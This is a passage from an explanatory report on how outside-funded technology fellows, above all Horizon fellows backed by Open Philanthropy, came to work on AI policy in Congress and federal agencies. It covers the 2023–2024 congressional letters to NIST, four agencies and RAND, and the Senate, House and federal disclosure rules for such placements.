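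TechCongress also recruits differently. Moore told Bordelon that he saw it as a red flag when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. In 2024 TechCongress made a one-time exception and recruited AI specialists for federal agencies. According to TechCongress's *AI Security Fellowship*, these fellows had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, and the rules covered board seats, consultancies and sources of financial support. These requirements address the interests of fellows and their partners or dependents, but not those of TechCongress's donors.

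Horizon and TechCongress overlap more in the subjects their fellows work on than in their recruiting. The Washington Examiner treated it as significant that a Horizon fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked in support of export controls. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a fellow who worked on export controls at the same committee, and another who did so at the House committee on competition with China. Committees that handle these issues give such work to whichever technical people they have, so the topic alone is weak evidence that a funder chose it.

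Horizon's comparison is awkward because Horizon has helped to fund both of the programmes that Zwetsloot and Levine named, so they are not wholly separate examples of how outside funding works. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the AI group, which Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Impala, a database of grantmakers, also lists $240,000 to TechCongress. These sums are small beside the programmes' other income, and helping a rival programme is consistent with wanting more experts in government, whoever places them. The fellowships are also on friendly terms, and TechCongress (2026) shows its new fellows touring Capitol Hill with Horizon's.

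A case from the executive branch makes the practice look worse. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Winters (2022) summarised the findings in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has criticised Schmidt's influence on AI policy. One of the staff later became the office's chief of staff, and the office's lawyers urged another to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, so unlike a purely charitable donor, he could gain financially from government policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics in Politico's 2023 report, said Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

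| Staff | Who paid | Known share | How outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, smaller foundations | About 40% from Good Ventures, 2022–2024 | Open Philanthropy's website for the first class; later, mostly tax filings |
| AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | Five technology companies, foundations, nonprofits, individuals | About 35% from the companies | AAAS gave the figure to Politico |
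| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation technology fellows, 2023 | Google and Facebook as named sponsors | Unknown | The fellows' descriptions named the company |
| TechCongress fellows | Hoffman at first; later Knight, Ford, Packard, Hewlett, Horizon | Unknown | Funders' announcements and grant pages |
| White House science staff, to 2022 | Schmidt Futures, indirectly | Unknown | A press investigation |

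Open Philanthropy evidently did nothing unusual by paying for staff in government through a nonprofit. Someone who objects to its fellows but not to those of AAAS needs a reason other than closeness to AI companies, because the AAAS group took money from the companies themselves.

There are two better reasons. The foundation at first recruited people who shared its priorities, and it also funded many of Congress's other advisers. RAND, a large think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and CSET had received far more. An aide who doubted a Horizon fellow's advice and called RAND or CSET for a second opinion might have reached another recipient of the same foundation's money. Both think tanks told Politico that funders do not influence their conclusions. They may well be right, but the aide could not take the connection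 into account without knowing about it.

The comparison with other fellowships is no evidence that the practice is sound. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed Bordelon to a problem unrelated to donors' motives. Technology fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress keeps losing what they have learned. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Graves considered fellowships the least bad option as long as Congress would not pay for permanent staff.

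### Experts on Congress's own payroll

Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators oversaw the office, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years at the request of committee leaders. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. According to Transformer, the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves, who in 2018 proposed with Kosar that Congress revive it, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

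Congress has not revived the office, but it has adopted some smaller measures. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". In 2020 TechCongress ran a digital service fellowship to help Congress move its work online, which led the House to create and fund its own digital service. After its 2025 class, TechCongress counted 35 former fellows who had joined the permanent staff.

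A lack of money hardly explains why Congress has done so little, since the legislative branch accounts for a tiny part of federal spending and Congress sets its own budget. Kosar argues that voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will call for more. A Democratic aide in Senator Ron Wyden's office anonymously told Bordelon that fellowships were an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts and that Wyden would support money for permanent staff, which would reduce the need for fellowships. Moore, whose organisation depends on the present arrangement, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that expertise "needs to live in-house".

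A revived technology office would replace only part of what fellows do. It could give every member a trustworthy account of how AI systems work, but it would not draft a senator's bill or prepare questions for a hearing that afternoon. Offices need bigger staff budgets for that work, and more of them would have to create jobs like the one Representative Moran advertised in October 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career staff who already work for Congress or the administration. Its fellows don't depend on a donor for their salaries, though a related programme it co-sponsors takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

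## What the congressional letters of 2023 and 2024 asked

Congress did little to hire permanent experts of its own, but between December 2023 and September 2024 a few members sent six letters asking about the outside groups that supplied experts. Leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency in the Commerce Department, about grants for AI safety research. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about borrowed staff and to the RAND Corporation about its help with President Biden's executive order on AI.

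None of the six letters went to Open Philanthropy or Horizon, and the House letter was not about fellows at all.

| Date | From | To | Main request | Deadline | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party | NIST | A briefing on how its AI Safety Institute would award research money | None in the members' published summary | NIST told reporters it had made no decisions |
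| 1 July 2024 | Cruz | Commerce, National Science Foundation, Federal Trade Commission, Transportation | Lists of borrowed staff with their agreements, and details of who worked on AI | 15 July 2024 | None known |
| 13 September 2024 | Cruz | RAND | Its part in the executive order, the people involved, and who at RAND had outside pay | 27 September 2024 | None known, though RAND later described its role to Fox News |

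### The House letter and the unnamed grantees

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute as an internal unit after Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. NIST (2024) said the institute would develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for safe AI. The institute also planned to fund outside researchers, and the House members wrote about that funding.

Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, led the letter. The leaders of the research subcommittee, Republican Mike Collins and Democrat Haley Stevens, also signed, as did the leaders of the oversight subcommittee, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Valerie Foushee. The six asked NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, for a briefing on the institute's process and its use of funds, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST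 AI Safety Research* (Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, 2023). They expected NIST to award the money openly and to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

The members wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, and that its researchers disagreed about scope and definitions. Good tests of whether an AI system is trustworthy could take years to develop, and the members did not want NIST to rush. They were also wary of funding studies with invalid methods or work that companies kept secret, as Nextgov reported in *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

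The members did not ask about donors, and they named neither Open Philanthropy nor any group that NIST meant to fund. Nextgov's coverage of the letter did not mention RAND either. The connection to RAND comes from Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, published the same month, which relied on two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. Both said that RAND was an intended recipient, and that committee members and staff were uneasy about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk.

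The policy specialist was hostile to RAND, and a technology company could have its own reasons to want to keep a think tank that favoured AI licensing away from AI standards. But the letter gives the two sources some support. In a footnote, the members cited a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not undergone academic peer review.

Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said on the record that NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, that the agency intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups. There was no apparent competition and no public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The members sent their letter three days after that briefing. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND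 was one of the groups, and she would not name the other.

A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The agency would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND on 2 November.

There is therefore good evidence that NIST had planned to award money without a competition, and it is fairly likely that RAND would have received some of it. Only the unnamed sources support the claim that Open Philanthropy's money troubled the committee. The reasons the members gave in writing would apply to any grantee, regardless of its donors.

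RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and the head of CSET had already testified at the House Science Committee's hearing of 22 June 2023, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The committee also had a Horizon fellow that autumn. Its leaders still criticised a field that Open Philanthropy was paying to build up.

The signers did not oppose the institute. Ten weeks later, three of them, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren, joined three other members in asking for another $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office.

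### Whether RAND got the grant

NIST told Wired that it had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired article that AIPressRoom reposted. On 19 December, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, but Wired could not tell whether the letter had prompted the request.

It is unclear whether the RAND grant went ahead. RAND does not appear in NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards*, which includes a grant of nearly $250,000 to the National Academy of Sciences for work that includes AI. In September 2024 NIST (2024) said it had used the same programme to fund a new AI centre at Carnegie Mellon University. But the list is incomplete and covers only that programme, and an agency can pay for research in other ways. NIST may have dropped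 the RAND plan after Congress objected, or it may have gone ahead without an announcement.

### RAND's money from Open Philanthropy

RAND attracted this attention partly because it had just become one of Open Philanthropy's larger grantees in AI policy. The usual figure for 2023, "more than $15 million", comes from Politico and combines $5.5 million given in April for work on AI with $10 million given in May for biosecurity. Cruz later used a figure of $16 million, which leaves out the biosecurity grant and adds the April grant to a further $10.5 million given in October 2023, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

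The three gifts total at least $26 million for the year. The total may be $30 million, because an undated Open Philanthropy page lists the biosecurity gift as $14 million. It is unclear why this differs from Politico's number. The foundation also lists three other gifts worth $13.5 million, at least two of them from 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025.

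Matheny could spend the three gifts of 2023 at his discretion. He put the April money into a research fund and a technology policy training programme, which prepares people for policy work much as Horizon does. Open Philanthropy explained that it had been impressed by his earlier work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, an intelligence research agency. A gift on these terms gives the donor little formal control over what RAND studies, though a donor that trusts the recipient has less need for control.

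RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico in October 2023 that the money did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis.

### The licensing proposal and the executive order

In the month of the first gift, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, was promoting a plan for Congress to license advanced AI. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. Politico, which reported the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, said the plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to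 keep the document and his authorship off the public internet.

Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final. That is a common reason, and the staffers presumably knew who had sent them the proposal. Still, about 40 offices may have had a draft law from a RAND scientist while neither the public nor the companies it would have governed could read it. This supports the complaint about hidden influence better than most of the evidence about fellows does, although Alstott was a think-tank employee, and such employees routinely talk to Congress. It is unclear whether any staffers knew that Open Philanthropy had begun to fund RAND's work on AI.

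The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence that the grant influenced Alstott than it seems. He had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, and Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, so he probably did not need a grant to persuade him that advanced AI was dangerous. More plausibly, the foundation funded RAND because people like Matheny and Alstott were there.

Alstott repeated his warnings publicly that September in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Six weeks later Biden signed the executive order, which gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Section 4 of the order imposed reporting requirements, which are much milder than licensing. Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models had to report on their training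 and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report that they had them.

RAND's part in the order is known mainly from a second Politico investigation, published in December 2023, which Cruz relays in his letter to Matheny. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said that RAND had helped the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico found that Alstott and others at RAND had gone further and supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4.

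In September 2025 RAND told Fox News, for its article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Matheny's earlier remark, which was about RAND rather than about him personally. RAND and Politico agree that researchers at a think tank that received Open Philanthropy money helped the White House with an order on a subject the foundation prioritises, and disagree mostly about how much of the text those researchers wrote.

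### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Cruz sent nearly identical letters to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Transportation Department. He signed them alone and asked for answers within two weeks. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz began by noting that the White House had announced in April that agencies had finished everything the order required within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. He asked who had done the rest of the work.

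He suggested that the agencies had borrowed people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but acknowledged that they could have paused other projects or given their existing employees more to do. About 100 tasks, spread across the whole federal workforce, hardly require undisclosed extra staff. His theory was possible, but there was little reason to prefer it to the more ordinary explanations.

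Cruz's questions were better than the theory behind them. He asked each agency to list everyone working there under the Act or a similar programme, with their titles, offices and duties, and to supply each person's written agreement. He also asked how many employees had been newly hired for AI work, how many did it on top of other duties, and how many had moved to it full-time. Complete answers would have shown whether borrowed staff did the work. They would also have been useful to people who did not share his suspicions because, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted in its report on the letters, the government has no complete central record of such loans.

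Each agency was also asking Congress to fund new positions. Commerce wanted 39 more connected with AI or the offices handling it, 33 of them at NIST. The FTC wanted ten to deal with new technology in advertising, as Cruz noted in the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to its chair, Lina Khan. Transportation wanted nine, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Secretary Pete Buttigieg. These requests gave Cruz a sound reason, unrelated to billionaires, to ask who already worked at the agencies, since the committee had to judge whether they needed more staff.

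The NSF's case shows how broad the request was. Cruz observed in the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to the NSF's director that the agency wanted funding to help support 1,630 people on loan under the Act but had not said where they came from or what they would work on. Many were presumably academic scientists with no part in AI policy. Collecting all their agreements in two weeks would have been a lot of work. A narrower question about AI staff might have been harder to ignore.

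Cruz's choice of agencies also meant that even full answers could not have tested most of his claim. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, but of the three, he wrote only to Commerce. He probably left out the other two because his committee lacked jurisdiction over them. In each letter he sent, he cited the committee's authority over the agency.

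He also did not ask who funded the organisations that lent the staff. An agreement for a Horizon fellow would normally name Horizon, but need not mention Open Philanthropy. An agency could have answered every question completely without disclosing Open Philanthropy's funding, which David Skaggs, the former congressman who objected to Horizon's role as an intermediary, wanted offices to know about.

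Cruz's staff had already contacted the four agencies informally and received no response. None of the agencies appears to have replied publicly to the letters either.

### From a philanthropist to "large AI technology companies"

Cruz cited Eric Schmidt's funding of White House science staff and Moskovitz's funding of fellows as examples of private money paying for officials. For the second, he relied on a March 2024 New York Post article. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were in effect shaping Biden's AI policy from within to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

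This does not follow, because in neither example did a company pay anyone's salary. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but his fellows' money came from a foundation, and Cruz gave no evidence that Facebook or any other company had a say in it. Tim Stretton, the watchdog whom Politico had quoted nine months earlier, also blurred the distinction between company and foundation funding when he spoke of the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress.

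Moskovitz had ties to AI companies. He took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to OpenAI. Such ties might give a donor a reason to favour those companies, but they do not make the donor the companies' agent, and in 2023 the people and companies concerned disagreed about licensing. Matheny and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it to Congress, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

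Cruz gave some better evidence of company connections in a footnote. He named two officials who had worked for leading developers: Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, at the AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins, formerly of Google DeepMind, at the National Security Council. These are real links to large companies, but they are past jobs, so a list of borrowed staff would not reveal them unless the officials were also on loan.

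In his letters, Cruz asked the agencies whether they had any borrowed staff and who they were. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, referred to "Big-Tech funded AI fellows" as though he had already found some.

Through a freedom of information request, the Washington Examiner obtained papers of the kind Cruz requested, for Ben Buchanan's loan from Georgetown to the Biden White House, and reported on them in April 2026. The papers show that Georgetown was reimbursed, which does not fit Cruz's description of such loans as a way to get talent "at no cost". They also show that Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Buchanan from the think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

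### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Much of his letter is about censorship. Cruz argued that the administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked and now wanted to control what AI systems could tell people. He mocked Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, for her remarks on AI, and wrote that leaders of the organisations and companies he described were funding her campaign.

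He asked RAND to explain in detail its part in drafting the executive order and to identify everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He wanted the names of former federal employees RAND had hired since the order, and a list of its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation. He also asked which employees, fellows and contractors had received pay from another organisation for their work at RAND since January 2021. This request came closest of any in the six letters to the fellowship dispute, because it would cover the Horizon fellows working at RAND.

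His claims vary a good deal in quality.

| Cruz's claim about RAND | What supports it |
|---|---|
| It helped with the executive order | RAND acknowledges giving advice |
| Its staff wrote substantial drafts, especially of section 4 | Politico's reporting, which goes further than RAND's account |
| The order contains all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony | Cruz's own comparison of the two texts |
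| Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million for work on AI risk | The foundation's grant pages |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing; Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money |
| Its work on misinformation made its role in the order "unsurprising" | Inference from a report and two Homeland Security contracts |

Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, so the "charitable arm" claim gets the direction of the money wrong. Cruz linked RAND to the AI companies through Matheny, Tasha McCauley and Open Philanthropy itself. Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. McCauley held an adjunct post at RAND and had left OpenAI's board the previous November. These two personal ties are matters of record, and a reader of RAND's work on AI would reasonably want to know about them, but they don't show that either company was involved in the order.

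Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, apparently meaning its advisory board. Either way, the connection mattered for disclosure because Matheny advised Horizon while running a think tank that hosted its fellows, and the same foundation funded both organisations.

The match between the testimony and the order is harder to interpret. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, when a draft of the order must have been well advanced, and Biden signed it six weeks later. If RAND researchers were sending text to the White House, they would recommend the same things to the Senate. But White House staff who already agreed with them could have produced much the same overlap. The match is good evidence that RAND got what it wanted, but weaker evidence that RAND changed what the administration did.

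Cruz used campaign rhetoric, but he had also identified a matter of public interest. A private organisation had supplied text for a major presidential order while taking large gifts from a donor with strong views on the subject, and the public did not know exactly who had written what. RAND does not appear to have published an answer to his letter.

### What came of the letters

That November Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that researches AI policy. In *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, the Senate Commerce Committee set out his argument that the Centre had lobbied American officials, commented on proposed rules and spoken at a Senate forum without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign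 principal to register and disclose it. Cruz's letter concerned the Centre's lobbying, not fellows.

One of Cruz's objections to the Centre was that it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, which he took as a sign of "left-wing social policy". A year earlier, the academics in Politico's report had complained that Open Philanthropy's network paid too little attention to harms of roughly this kind. Both wanted to know who was behind the AI advice Washington was getting, but their complaints about it were opposite.

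Axios suggested that the July letters could start a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They did, and Cruz became chairman of the committee. He had already killed a bill on the AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). But no findings about borrowed staff seem to have followed the letters. President Trump revoked Biden's order within days of taking office, and the officials Cruz had written to were gone. Any further inquiry into the Act would have concerned the administration of Cruz's own party, which has also used it to hire AI experts, as Buchanan pointed out. Cruz's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about the letters in 2026.

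Congressional interest has since shifted to foreign money. In July 2026 six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI. Their letter (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026) covers Chinese and Russian state media, opposition to data centres and the registration of foreign agents, but does not mention fellows.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised. One category is ties between the White House and industry, so the new majority may ask Trump's officials some of the questions that Cruz asked Biden's.

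## What the existing rules require fellows and offices to disclose

No rule for Congress or the executive branch requires anyone to name the funder behind a placement organisation. The Senate keeps a public form that names whoever pays the fellow. The House sets conditions for fellowships but collects no paperwork. Federal agencies sign an agreement with the organisation that lends the fellow and keep it in their files. An office could follow all these rules and still not know that Good Ventures had supplied about 40% of Horizon's money.

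### The Senate's public form

Under paragraph 6 of Senate Rule 41, supervisors must report anyone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks while paid by a source outside the government. The supervisor is the senator in a senator's own office and the chair on a committee, except that the senior minority member supervises minority staff. The rule exempts people who normally work less than eight hours a week.

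The report is a short form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). It has boxes for the fellow's name, office, weekly hours, dates of service and pay, and for the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization" that provides the pay. The supervisor and the fellow both sign it. The first report is due within a week after the fellow passes four weeks of service, another at the end of each quarter, and a last one within a week of the fellow's departure. A year-long fellowship that starts in August should therefore result in six reports. The reports go to the Senate's Office of Public Records, where anyone can read them.

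For a Horizon fellow, the sponsoring organisation is Horizon. The form has no box for the sponsor's donors or for the subject the fellow works on. If the offices of Heinrich, Rounds and Young followed the rule in 2023, a member of the public could have learned from these forms that Horizon was paying their fellows, but not who funded Horizon.

The form lists whoever pays the fellow, so a funder that pays through another organisation may not appear on it. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some of its first fellows directly and others through a partner organisation. The form, a public Senate document, would have listed Open Philanthropy for the fellows it paid directly and the partner for the others, even though Open Philanthropy was the funder in both cases.

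Full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days in a calendar year must also agree in writing to follow the same conduct code as Senate employees (paragraph 4 of the rule, in the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *The Senate Code of Official Conduct*, 2021). They must take training in the code within 60 days of starting, according to a separate committee page.

The code treats a fellow's outside salary as though the Senate paid it. On a plain reading, the best-paid fellows therefore fall under the law that requires senior congressional staff earning roughly $150,000 or more a year to publish their finances. Horizon's standard salary of $130,000 is below that threshold, but it pays senior fellows $190,000 or more. Anyone who files must list sources of income, investments worth more than $1,000, outside positions, and employers who paid them more than $5,000 in either of the two previous years.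 A report would show whether a fellow had recently worked for OpenAI or still held a stake in it. The former OpenAI employee in Senator Blumenthal's office probably did not have to file one, since Horizon's standard salary in 2023 was $105,000.

The Senate's ethics manual also bars fellows from working on issues in which the company or industry paying for them has an interest, and it requires fellows and their senators to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, quotes these rules in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. A strict reading would have kept the 2023 AAAS fellows from working on AI, because technology companies supplied about a third of that group's money. It is much less clear how the restriction applies to fellows funded by a foundation, which belongs to no industry.

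### What the Senate's files contain

POGO reviewed all 2,014 fellowship records on file at the Office of Public Records on 22 April 2016 and found that about 27% did not identify the source of the fellow's pay and about 24% did not give the amount. The records include both supervisors' reports and fellows' own agreements to follow the code, so the percentages for supervisors' reports alone may differ.

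Other fellows had no records at all. IEEE-USA, an association of electrical engineers, publishes a list of the 87 fellows it has sent to Congress since 1974. A little under half worked in the Senate, and POGO found no paperwork for 76% of those. Some of the older records may be lost, but there were recent gaps too. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms between 1997 and 2000 and then none until after 2011, although it had fellows during that time. POGO attributed the gaps mainly to ignorance of the rule, which the Senate's training documents did not directly mention.

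The records also show that intermediaries complicated disclosure before Horizon existed. AAAS places some fellows who are paid by other scientific societies. Some of these fellows named AAAS as the source of their pay, and others named the society. An IEEE-USA fellow who worked for Senator Jon Tester in 2010 and 2011 named AAAS, so his form did not show that an engineers' association had sponsored him. Offices had evidently never settled whether the Senate wanted them to report the organization that placed a fellow or the one that paid.

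The form works best when the payer is the one who stands to gain. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had paid for at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2011 Alexander became the senior Republican on the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget, and in 2015 he became its chairman. Anyone who saw UT-Battelle's name on a form could spot the possible conflict. Horizon's name wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because Horizon has no contract or bill of its own at stake.

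In 2016, a reader had to visit the office during business hours to see any of this. POGO's figures are ten years old, and compliance may have improved since. The form still has no question about who funds the sponsor.

### The House's conditions

House offices can host fellows under an exception to the House's 1977 ban on "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget. The commission that proposed the ban wanted a "wall" between official and private funds, according to a 1990 letter in the ethics manual. An advisory opinion later extended the ban to free labour, on the grounds that donated work and donated money are the same kind of help. The opinion exempted educational programmes that mainly benefit the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests.

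The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) sets out the conditions for using the exception. An organisation unconnected with any congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places people in their own offices. Fellows should not be given duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, or to anyone else they are affiliated with, beyond broadening the fellows' own knowledge.

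The manual illustrates this last condition with a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example is more lenient than the rule because it excludes her only from legislation with direct benefits. Both the example and the Senate's form treat the sponsor and the interested party as the same.

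How this applies to Horizon depends on the meaning of "affiliated", which the manual does not define. A fellow on Horizon's payroll is plainly affiliated with Horizon. The link to Open Philanthropy is weaker, though it would have been hard to deny for someone with the title of Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellow. Even then, an office would have to decide whether a foundation benefits when Congress adopts a policy that it favours but that would bring it no money, such as export controls on chips.

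Horizon's fellows also don't fit the House's definitions perfectly. The manual describes a fellow as someone on an established mid-career education programme whose usual employer keeps paying them, which describes the pharmaceutical scientist better than someone Horizon recruited to be a fellow. This is probably a technicality, since in another of the manual's examples a member may accept a visiting fellow whose only income is a stipend from an educational programme. The committee encourages offices to ask it for guidance when they are unsure about a programme.

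POGO found that the House Clerk collected no forms on fellows and that no rule required any. The 2022 manual doesn't require fellows to file anything either. If an office asks for a sponsor's letter, the letter goes into that office's own files. Of the fellows Politico identified in 2023, there should therefore be a public record for the one at the Senate Commerce Committee, but not necessarily for the one at the House Science Committee.

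Enforcement against the fellow is also weak. One passage of the manual requires paid fellows to obey the same rules as House employees, but according to another, the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ. The House Committee on Ethics confirms in its chapter on gifts that fellows paid by outside sources are not House employees, and recommends that offices hold them to the rules anyway. The member is responsible for compliance. In the 1990s, for instance, the committee found that a volunteer who informally advised Newt Gingrich had not been part of any proper educational programme, and told Gingrich to make sure it did not happen again.

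### Borrowing staff for federal agencies

Section 209 of the federal criminal code generally bans outside pay for government work, so agencies need a law that lets them accept a worker on someone else's payroll. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone for up to two years, and extend the assignment for two more, while the person's regular employer pays all, some or none of the cost. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024), legal scholars at Stanford, conclude in *Governing by Assignment* that this outside funding is lawful. They rely on the Office of Government Ethics, which advises agencies on ethics law and has explained that the arrangement does not violate section 209 because the Act provides for it.

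The Act almost certainly does not cover fellows in Congress, although Politico's account in October 2023 implied that it does. The law's definition of "Federal agency", printed in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, lists executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, among others, but not congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is hardly one of those. An inquiry into IPA agreements would therefore not find fellows in Congress.

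A nonprofit that wants to lend staff must show an agency that one of its main functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires the nonprofit to submit its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, proof of its nonprofit tax status and any other information about its functions. It does not require a list of donors. Once one agency has certified an organisation, others can accept the certification without reviewing the papers themselves.

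The agency, the lender and the fellow then sign a written agreement. Under the guidance in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agreement should at least state the fellow's job and salary, the goals of the assignment, the supervision arrangements, the split of costs and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply. It must name the lender as a party, but the guidance does not call for it to list the lender's sources of money.

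Two of OPM's conditions do not fit fellowships like Horizon's well. The lending organisation must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days, and it is unclear how someone a nonprofit has just recruited for a year would qualify. An academic such as Ben Buchanan meets this condition more easily. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people they have borrowed, because the programme is not meant to help people change careers. Horizon says most of its alumni move into permanent policy jobs, and the data scientist it placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security received an offer to stay, though it is unclear whether that placement used the Act. Agencies can also bring in outside experts under other programmes.

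### Ethics law for borrowed staff

People on loan to an agency are subject to most of the ethics rules that apply to its permanent staff. Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies of this in a 2006 memo, after his office had clarified that its standards of conduct apply in full to people on loan (Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*).

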